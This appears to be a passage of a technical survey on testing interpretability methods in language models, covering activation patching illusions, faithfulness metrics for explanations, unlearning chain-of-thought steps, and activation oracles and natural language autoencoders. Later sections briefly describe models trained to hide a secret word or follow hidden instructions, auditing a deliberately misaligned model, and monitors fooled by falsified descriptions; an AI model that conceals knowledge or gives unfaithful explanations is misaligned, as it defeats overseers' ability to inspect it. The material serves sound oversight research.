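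| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: effective part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: direction found by the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: effective part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

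The MLP direction behaves like (1, 1)/√2 in the example. Replacing all the hidden activations doesn't help, and removing the ignored part of the direction takes away most of its effect. The two parts also have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), as the derivation predicts. The residual-stream direction passes the test that the MLP direction fails. It also resembles the direction that would most change the attention of the name-copying heads, which was computed without any patching (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

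The test used new names and a new sentence template, so memorising the training prompts doesn't explain the result. It also isn't limited to single directions. A 100-dimensional patch in the MLP reduced the preference by 62%, but the reduction fell to 17% when the experimenters separated the ignored and effective parts and patched them independently.

The most informative control replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of similar scale, and the search then found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the direction's effect must come from the layer's position in the network and not from anything the layer computes.

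The second set of experiments tested GPT-2 XL on 40 pairs of facts from CounterFact, covering eight relations. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction along which patching would change the model's answer. For example, patching from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many of these patches worked, but as with the names, the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and replacing all the hidden activations did almost nothing.

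### From a patch to a weight edit

Each of these patches has a matching rank-one weight edit, which Makelov and colleagues prove in a few lines. Let A and B now be the hidden activations of any MLP at the patched token, and let W be its second matrix. Patching from A into B along v changes the layer's output by

δ = (vᵀA − vᵀB)Wv.

Choose any vector b with bᵀB = 1, and change the matrix to W + δbᵀ. For the input B, the output is then

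(W + δbᵀ)B = WB + δ(bᵀB) = WB + δ,

exactly as with the patch. Many vectors b satisfy the condition. The one that disturbs other inputs least is C⁻¹B/(BᵀC⁻¹B), which is ROME's formula with B as the key. The argument uses only the change in output, so it works equally well for faithful patches, illusory patches and patches along many directions.

In the two-number example, W is the row (0, 1) and the patch changes the output by 1. If C is the identity matrix, b = (−1, 0) and the edited row is (−1, 1). The layer now outputs 1 for B, as intended, but it does so by using the first number, which the original row multiplied by 0. The edit succeeded even though the original weights held nothing about the country.

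Unlike the patch, the edit also affects other inputs. For example, the edited row gives −1 for A, where the original gave 0. On the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL, though, the matching edits changed the model's answers about as often as the patches did.

This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that fact edits succeed at layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact. The edit needs hidden activations that distinguish the subject from others and a matrix that can write the new answer, and most layers have both. This is acceptable for an editing method, since its purpose is to change the model.

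Makelov and colleagues also approximated ROME edits with activation edits along a single direction. The two were very similar at layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, and removing the ignored part of the direction reduced the rewrite score to below 0.001. Some of this drop is built into the method, because the required output determines the effective part of the direction and the ignored part is used to identify the subject. The drop is therefore better evidence of how such an edit can work than of how the model recalls facts.

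### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They use Makelov and colleagues' own toy network to argue that the decomposition test can reject a direction that everyone accepts as faithful.

For an input x, the network's three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because its weight is 0, and the second is dormant, because its value is always 0. An equal mixture of these two is the illusory direction. If x is 1 and we patch from a run where x is 5, patching either the third unit or the illusory direction gives an output of 5.

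Wu and colleagues split the third unit into its ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and its effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the effective part alone, the output is 1.8, so the faithful direction loses 80% of its effect and looks illusory. The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 2.6.

| Direction | Whole direction | Effective part, original length | Effective part, scaled to length one |
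|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory mixture | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The last column matters because the patch formula assumes a direction of length one. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The network has only one output, so setting the state's position along the one effective direction completely determines that output. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede a related point in an appendix, where rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction take over the role of the third unit. But in GPT-2, the test did distinguish the direction in the MLP from the one in the residual stream.

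Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They repeated the name-order search and switched the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream but 4% in the MLP. Both rates are close to the original figures, but they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the logit-based measure, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%.

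That objection is weaker for the prompts tested. Their average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the correct name roughly 33 times as likely as the other name. Reducing the difference by 46.7% lowers that ratio to about 6, a large change for an edit to one direction in one layer. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share such a task, so editing only one would rarely switch the answer.

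The criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. They trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that the search then only has to find a direction that produces the other prompt's answer, and many directions may do so. This weakens the claim that the search would mislead a careful experimenter who trains on many facts and tests on new ones. It doesn't affect the explanation of ROME, because ROME also fits its new vector to a single fact.

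Both sides accept most of the measurements and expect such directions to be common in MLPs. They disagree about whether an explanation must follow the network's division into MLP layers and attention heads. Makelov and colleagues treat these components as meaningful units because researchers have found them doing different kinds of work. On their view, an explanation is wrong if it has information about name order passing through an MLP that normally contributes nothing. Wu and colleagues see no set of coordinates as preferred. They therefore think that one network may have several correct descriptions, and that a route that appears only under intervention reveals something about the network's structure.

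In the two-number example, one could also say that the MLP takes part by using both directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, whose contributions cancel. A patch along the second changes the output by −1, which exactly offsets the effect of the first. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, this account and the idle-layer account belong to the same equivalence class. No measurement of the layer in the example could separate them, since they describe one computation in two sets of coordinates.

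Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is the less likely explanation in real models. The random-weight result supports this view, because it would be strange for untrained weights to contain two meaningful pathways that happen to cancel. Their standard is also more relevant to whether a model uses a decoded concept when it answers, since that question is about ordinary runs.

### States that never occur in ordinary runs

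In the example, the patched state (0, 1) lies well away from both natural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that edits often produce such states, even without a search. For example, if the natural states for a concept fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and so outside the disc. The researchers prove that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

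They also found that three common methods produced edited states outside the natural distribution: shifts by a difference of averages, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search.

An edit that moves a state outside the natural region can be harmless. If the unusual part of the state has no effect on later layers, it cannot have influenced the answer. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways that the tested prompts don't reveal. Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. A hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally reaches an answer, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the answer.

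In a real model, it is hard to tell which edits worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 7B. A planted unit responds only when the model's internal state moves further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt. The pathways therefore don't change the model's ordinary answers on those prompts, and switching them off after an edit shows whether the edit depended on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits on two tasks, one a choice between "is" and "are" and the other a choice between "he" and "she".

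The obvious check, measuring how far the edited state lies from natural ones, performed badly. Liu and Chen report how often a detector would score an edit that worked through a planted pathway, the wrong mechanism, higher than one that worked without it, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so edits that worked through the planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than edits that worked without it. Neither this measure nor a related one scored above 0.62 on either task.

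It is better to check what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen rerun the edited model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. Suppose an edit gives the new answer a lead of 4 logits, the lead falls to 1 when the neurons are held in range, and a typical natural lead is 5. The score is the drop divided by the natural lead, (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, which is high enough to suggest that the answer depended on unnatural activity.

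This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range. The test's design partly explains these high scores, since holding neurons in range comes close to switching the planted units off. In the harder case, the pathway was spread over 128 neurons that each stayed within their normal range, so only their combination was unnatural. Scores in the three larger models then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. When the later activations were first moved towards similar natural ones, most of these scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85, but the pronoun task in Qwen2.5 scored only 0.48. Liu and Chen describe this case as unsolved.

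Directions found by search are especially prone to this problem. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, and 81% to 100% of the successful edits got most of their effect from those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. Edits along a fixed direction can also activate a hidden pathway if they are too strong, because half of the planted units respond when a state moves too far in a natural direction. Setting the strength from an unedited run, as Gong and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

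It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5 7B, when a search was barred from using the genuine direction, about 30% of its successful edits on the "is" or "are" task depended on such neurons. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that successful edits in those models rarely use the most visible pathways, but don't rule out pathways made of unusual combinations, which the check often misses.

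### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The edits so far move a hidden state along straight lines. Some researchers instead use a more flexible mapping to convert the state into new variables, change one of them and convert the result back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this test can align any network with any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. The main assumptions are that different inputs give different hidden states and that every possible output can be reached from some hidden state.

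The assumptions suggest how this can happen. If the state identifies the input, the mapping can compute from it any variable the algorithm requires. When the experimenter changes one of these variables, the reverse mapping can return a state that leads to the algorithm's answer. The network only has to produce an output for each state it receives, because the mapping computes the variables.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task with Mary and John. Using nonlinear mappings, they reached 100% accuracy on edits to language models with random weights. They also aligned the task with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot perform it. By the usual standard, an untrained network would count as carrying out the algorithm perfectly.

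Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that the model represents concepts linearly, so the test would wrongly reject a concept represented nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. They also found that simpler mappings were enough to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed, so the simplest mapping that works depends on what the network has learned. An experimenter can run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and count only the trained model's improvement over that copy as evidence.

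This is a smaller concern for inverted relation maps and probe directions, because the experimenter fixes the direction without searching for edits that succeed, and the edit cannot compute the answer itself.

### When an edit fails although the model uses the concept

The same experiments on names include a false negative. Wu and colleagues searched for name order separately in each attention head of layer 8, and patching the best direction in any single head switched none of the answers. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that no head in the layer carries the concept. But patching a direction across the heads' combined output switched the answer about 48% of the time. Patching the two most important heads together switched it less than 20% of the time, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the information was spread over all the heads in the layer.

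For example, suppose a model holds three copies of a city's country, all encoding France. Each copy adds 1 to the score for France but would add −1 if it encoded Germany, and the model answers "France" whenever the total is positive.

| Copies changed to Germany | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | France |
| 1 | 1 | France |
| 2 | −1 | Germany |
| 3 | −3 | Germany |

Changing the copies one at a time never changes the answer, so a test that counts only switched answers would reject all three. A graded score would show that each change removes two-thirds of the model's preference for "France", which is a reason to use this score even though Wu and colleagues distrust it. Reporting both scores protects against wrongly confirming or wrongly rejecting a concept, because the graded score detects partial contributions and the count shows whether they are enough to change the answer.

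Copies of the concept may also be at other tokens, if attention copied the country there before the edited layer, or at other layers, as Hochman and colleagues' results suggest. One remedy is to edit the concept at every layer, as Chanin and colleagues did, or at every token that might hold it.

Backup components cause a different kind of failure, because they respond to the edit itself. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that disabling one component can activate later components that are normally dormant. Suppose a head contributes 4 units towards "France", and a backup head contributes 3 units only when the first head is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the total by only 1 unit, so the head looks a quarter as important as it is.

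The experimenter can detect this by disabling the first head while holding later components at their values from the ordinary run. In the example, the drop would then be the full 4 units. However, this method combines a disabled head with later activity that would never normally accompany it. The result measures how much the head contributes in an ordinary run, not what would happen if the model lost it.

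Backup components are mainly a problem when an edit deletes a concept. Replacing France with Germany still leaves a country for later layers to use, so it may be less likely to trigger components that respond to missing information. But a backup component that reads a separate copy of the original country could still favour "France".

### Choosing the right check

The usual control for damage is to repeat the edit along a random direction of equal length, but an illusory direction passes this test easily. The effect of an edit depends on the product of its direction's components along the disconnected and dormant directions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√3,072 along each, so the product is about 1/3,072, compared with 1/2 for the best mixture of the two. The random edit would therefore be around 1,500 times weaker than the illusory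 one, even though we learn nothing from the latter's success about how the model normally works.

When a direction was found by a search, a better control is to repeat the search where it should fail, such as in a layer with random weights, in an untrained model, or with the genuine direction excluded. If the search still succeeds, then the search alone can produce the result.

| Check | Error it can expose | Sign of the error | What it can miss |
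|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the direction into ignored and effective parts | False confirmation through an idle direction | The effective part alone has little effect | Idle directions in places where later layers ignore nothing |
| Holding later neurons within their natural range | False confirmation through unnatural states | The new answer loses its lead | Unnatural combinations of normal values |
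| Random direction of equal length | False confirmation through damage | The random edit also produces the new answer | Hidden pathways that a search has found |
| Repeating the search where it should fail | False confirmation through a flexible search | The search still succeeds | Hidden pathways specific to the trained model |
| Editing several heads, tokens or layers together | False rejection because of other copies | The joint edit works where single edits fail | Copies outside the edited places |
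| Holding later components at their ordinary values | False rejection because of backup | The edit's effect grows | Copies that the edit did not reach |

The first check is easiest in an MLP, where one matrix determines which directions don't affect the layer's output. In the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that left all later components unaffected, so they had to rely on earlier work about which heads mattered. They still recommend searching there, because everything written earlier at a token has to pass through the residual stream. An MLP can contain an idle direction because information can bypass it.

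Joint edits can replace a wrong rejection with a wrong confirmation. Changing the country at every layer leaves fewer copies of France, but it also disturbs the model more, which may force the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The experimenter should therefore give the random control the same number of edits at the same strength, and check later neurons again after the joint edit.

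Replacing the whole state at a token, which served as the upper bound in the tests of inverted relation maps, helps detect both errors. If a direction moves the answer towards "Germany" but copying Berlin's entire state into the same place doesn't, as happened in layer 8's MLP, the direction is probably using an idle pathway. If only the whole state has an effect, the edit used the right place but the wrong direction. If neither has an effect, the next step is to look for copies of the country at other tokens and layers before concluding that the model ignores it.

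## Using edited models to check explanations in words

Some interpretation methods produce sentences instead of directions or lists of tokens. For example, a model can explain its own answer, or a second model can describe the first one's hidden states. A sentence is hard to turn into an edit, so experimenters use editing differently. They first edit the model's stored knowledge so that they know the reason for its answer, then check whether the method reports that reason.

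An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer, and a convincing explanation may be unfaithful. Researchers have proposed several measures of faithfulness, but these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. For this reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem."

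### One answer, two reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test measures of faithfulness with a method they call Causal Diagnosticity. They take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and edit two copies of a model, one to encode that Rihanna is a lawyer and the other that she is a researcher. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. This explanation and the corresponding one about a researcher are both fluent, false in the real world and consistent with the answer, so those properties can't be used to identify the faithful one.

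Diagnosticity is how often a measure scores the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one. Over n pairs,

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n,

where d is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the two scores are equal, and 0 if it scores lower. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A measure that got 60 of 100 pairs right, 20 wrong and tied on 20 would score 0.7.

There are four tasks, and the experimenters wrote the explanations to match the edits.

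- Fact-checking uses yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna, built from CounterFact.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One copy has Lyon as the capital of France, so it can reach "France" only because Paris is a French city, not because Paris is the capital.
- Object counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, the answer is still two.
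- Multi-hop reasoning asks questions such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Eastwood has seven in both copies, while Baldwin has three in one and four in the other.

Four of the measures change the explanation and compare the probability of the model's answer before the change (p) and after it (p′). Early Answering cuts the explanation short, Filler Tokens replaces every character with three dots, and Adding Mistakes swaps a word for its opposite. The score for these three is the fall in probability, p − p′. Paraphrasing rewords the explanation, which shouldn't lower the probability if the explanation is faithful, so its score is 1 − (p − p′).

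Of the other two measures, simulatability checks whether a smaller model predicts the answer better when it has the explanation. CC-SHAP estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The table gives each measure's diagnosticity, first in Qwen2.5 7B and then in Gemma 2 9B.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop |
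|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
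| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler Tokens did best overall, and Simulatability stayed close to 0.5 everywhere. Most pairs presumably tie on Simulatability, because it only records whether the smaller model's prediction is right, and both explanations begin with the same "No". A coarse scale hurts other measures too. When Zaman and Srivastava scored Filler Tokens only on whether the answer changed, its diagnosticity on fact-checking in Qwen fell from 0.828 to 0.500.

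Filler Tokens succeeds because p′ almost cancels when we compare the two explanations' scores. The measure turns both explanations into rows of dots, so p′ is nearly the same for both. The comparison then depends mainly on whether the model is more confident in "No" after the faithful explanation than after the unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing each whole explanation with the same short run of dots, which makes p′ identical for the pair. Diagnosticity rose on every task except object counting, where it hardly changed.

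### Checking that the edits worked

If an edit fails, the explanation labelled faithful may not be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava used perplexity to check whether the edits had worked, assuming that an edited model should assign lower perplexity to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the analogy edits contradict well-known facts about capital cities. They therefore call the analogy results unreliable. On the analogy task, CC-SHAP scored 0.939 in Gemma and 0.318 in Qwen with the explanation before the answer.

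A short calculation shows how much failed edits matter. Suppose a share e of the pairs have their labels the wrong way round, and a measure picks the truly faithful explanation with probability a. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured diagnosticity is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5).

A good measure with a = 0.9 scores 0.82 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 0.5 when 50% are wrong, and 0.42 when 60% are wrong. At 60%, worse measures score higher than better ones. Comparisons between measures can therefore remain valid when some edits fail, but not when most of the edits on a task fail.

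### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The main experiments use in-context editing, so the two "edited models" have the same parameters and differ only in their prompts. Each prompt instructs the model to acknowledge a new fact and use it to answer. The faithful explanation repeats that fact almost word for word, so a measure can pass the test by responding to the agreement between the prompt and the explanation. Filler Tokens may well do this, since a model is likely to be more confident after two consistent statements than after two conflicting ones. The perplexity check has the same weakness, because models readily predict words that have just appeared.

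A high score therefore shows that a measure can detect a reason stated in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the measure can detect a reason the model recalls from its weights, such as the fact that Paris is in France, when the prompt doesn't state it.

Zaman and Srivastava also repeated three of the tasks in Qwen with MEMIT, which changes the weights. They left out multi-hop reasoning because its facts don't fit MEMIT's template.

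| Task | Filler Tokens, in-context edits | Filler Tokens, MEMIT | Perplexity check under MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.828 | 0.498 | Fell by nearly half |
| Analogy | 0.561 | 0.768 | Improved |
| Object counting | 0.630 | 0.496 | Improved |

They conclude that the editing method makes little difference overall, since the changes were not significant outside fact-checking, but the averages combine large changes in opposite directions. The formula predicts the fall on fact-checking when about half the labels are wrong, so the fall is weak evidence about Filler Tokens itself. The result for object counting is more troubling, because the edits worked better there and the measure still dropped to chance.

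Filler Tokens also lost its lead when Qwen wrote the explanations itself. It then scored between 0.485 and 0.528, and Paraphrasing ranked highest overall. On the analogy and counting tasks, the model's explanations often left out the edited fact, which left nothing in the pair for a measure to distinguish. Scores also did not improve steadily with model size. In instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, the score of Filler Tokens on analogies fell from 0.934 with 7 billion parameters to 0.218 with 72 billion, while its score on object counting rose from 0.663 to 0.903.

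The results have also changed between versions of the paper, so the ranking of measures is best treated as provisional. In an earlier version, Zaman and Srivastava reported 0.280 for Filler Tokens on fact-checking in Gemma, compared with 0.893 in the published version, and concluded that all the measures often failed to beat chance. In the published version, they note that the results depend heavily on whether a rise in the answer's probability counts for or against an explanation, which may account for part of the difference.

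### Unlearning one reasoning step at a time

Causal Diagnosticity tests measures, mostly on explanations that the experimenters wrote. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses weight edits to test explanations that models write themselves. These explanations are chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. For a question about the local language in Paris, a chain of thought might include the step "Paris is in France".

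Earlier tests deleted or altered a step in the model's written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Tutek and colleagues point out that the model still has the fact in its weights and can use it to answer. They instead train the model to forget the step, then ask the question again and have the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful.

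The training lowers the probability of the step's content words, while a penalty keeps the edited model's predictions on other reasoning steps close to the original model's. It changes only the second matrix of each MLP, the kind of matrix that ROME edits. An earlier attempt that targeted every word often left the model unable to write out reasoning. Each step gets its own copy of the model, so a chain of five steps requires five edits.

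Tutek and colleagues tested four small open models on up to 250 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Unlearning cut the probability of the target step by an average of 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset. Answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same at least 94.8% of the time, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points.

The table gives the percentage of chains in which unlearning at least one step changed the answer. The second figure in each cell comes from an older test, which inserts a mistake into the written reasoning.

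| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning changed the answer more often than tests on the text alone did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that such tests may underestimate faithfulness.

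Some of these changes are probably side effects. For Mistral on the sports questions, unlearning a step changed 5.2% of answers to other questions. A chain has about five steps and counts as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If side effects were independent, about 23% of chains (1 − 0.948⁵) would count as faithful even if no step mattered. The measured figure was 45%. This estimate is rough and may be too high, because some of the other sports questions draw on the same facts as the unlearned step. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, the same calculation gives 9%, compared with 22% measured. Side effects are unlikely to explain the whole result, but they make the raw percentages too high.

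The more thoroughly the model unlearned a step, the more often its answer changed (a correlation of 0.935). Tutek and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more general damage, so it would help to see how quickly answers to unrelated questions change as unlearning gets stronger.

When no answer changes, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the explanation may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changes they find are caused by unlearning the step.

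They also used another model to classify the reasoning that the models wrote after unlearning, and it classified 67% to 94% of cases as supporting a different answer. A high rate is unsurprising because they had selected cases in which the answer had already changed both with and without written reasoning.

People were poor judges of which steps matter. On 100 examples, their ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with how much unlearning the step lowered the answer's probability. The correlation rose to 0.27 when Tutek and colleagues excluded steps that made the answer more likely when unlearned.

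The test only applies when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses it with the same restriction. The test therefore can't assess explanations for problems that a model solves only by writing out the steps.

### Whose knowledge does a description contain?

A second model can also describe a hidden state in words. The experimenter inserts the state from the token "Paris" into this second model and asks, for example, which country the city is in. If the answer is "France", the second model may have read France from the state, or it may have read only Paris and supplied the country from its own training.

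Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They studied Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the describing model to answer questions about hidden states.

They first gave the describing model the original text instead of the hidden states. On six relations from the dataset used to test relation maps, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% this way, the same as LIT and well above the 38% for Patchscopes. They then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states and had Llama answer from the reconstruction, and it again averaged about 64%. Earlier evaluations on these relations therefore don't show that descriptions contain anything beyond the input.

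To find out, Li and colleagues trained the examined model on facts that the describing model couldn't know. Their dataset, PersonaQA, consists of biographies of invented people and interviews with them. Each person has six attributes, including a country and a favourite food. A copy of the model without this training then described the trained model's hidden states. In one version of the dataset, the attributes match what a person's name suggests. A second version shuffles the attributes among people, and a third uses made-up countries, foods and other attributes. The table shows accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

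| Planted facts | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The descriptions were moderately accurate only when the describing model could have guessed the attribute from the name. When the hidden states came from the model trained on shuffled facts, the descriptions matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that model had learned. Patchscopes did somewhat better than LIT on the shuffled facts, but it is counted as correct if the right answer appears in its output for any layer, which gives it many chances to guess a common sport or board game.

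Li and colleagues then trained the describing model on made-up facts too. LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35% when the examined model had also been trained on these facts, compared with 27% and 37% when it had not. Training the examined model on the facts therefore made no visible difference, and a correct description could include a fact absent from the examined model. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this experiment, so guessing also accounts for part of these scores.

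The zero scores on made-up facts are less conclusive, because the hidden states passed to the describing model may have contained little information about those facts. If so, even an excellent describing model would have failed. Li and colleagues confirmed that the examined model had learned the facts, but a model can learn a fact without representing it in those particular states. In the later experiment, a linear probe trained on the examined model's states averaged only about 25%, no better than LIT.

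### Newer describing models

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report better results after training describing models on about a million varied examples. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines, and it receives that model's hidden states along with a question in plain language. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle was trained on the original Gemma, so its training did not reveal the secret words. It named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In a second test, the examined model followed a hidden instruction encoded in its prompt, and the oracle scored 59%, only slightly above the earlier methods' 52%.

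These results show that a describing model can sometimes report planted information it didn't already have. However, a secret word may be an easier target than a biographical fact, because a model giving hints about "moon" is likely to represent the moon throughout the conversation. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also leave a trace that is unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by making ordinary conversations 90% of the training data for the secret-word models. They also claim some success with biographical facts, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles give few correct answers on PersonaQA.

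An oracle can answer wrongly even when the information is present. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested forty newly trained models with secret words and found that generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the correct word when the oracle answers freely. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore gives separate scores for whether a concept is decodable from the hidden states, how highly the oracle ranks it, and whether the oracle names it or a close synonym.

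Natural language autoencoders learn to describe hidden states without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns a hidden state into text, and another tries to reconstruct the state from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a test with a planted cause, automated auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditors with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

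A description can help an auditor and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with pairs of descriptions, much like Causal Diagnosticity. For 40 conversations, the true description of a hidden state beat descriptions of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent descriptions with one, two or four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time (chance is 50%). The paper attributes this to the training objective, which rewards text that distinguishes one hidden state from another, whether or not each claim is true.

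Further training doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) finds that as training continues, descriptions predict a model's behaviour better but include more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose a fabrication the model didn't admit. Scores on all their tests improved early in training, but some later fell.

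### Whether the planted fact produced the answer

Every test with a planted reason assumes that the edit determined the answer. In the fact-checking task, the answer provides some evidence of this, since an unedited model would say that Rihanna is a singer. In the other three tasks, the edit doesn't change the answer. A model that ignored the edit would still count two fruits, for example, so a correct answer doesn't show which reason the model used.

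The assumption is also harder to defend when the reasoning has more steps. Edited models often fail to combine the new fact with others, and some return to the old answer when the context changes. For the test to be valid, the edit has to control the answer that the explanation is about, though it doesn't have to affect everything the model has learned. Such control is most plausible for questions that ask directly about the edited fact, but explanations are least needed for those questions.

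A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. If a description includes a planted fact that was absent from both the prompt and the describing model, the information almost certainly came from the hidden states, although the examined model may not have used it. When the fact is missing from the description, the method may have failed, or the fact may have played no part in the answer.

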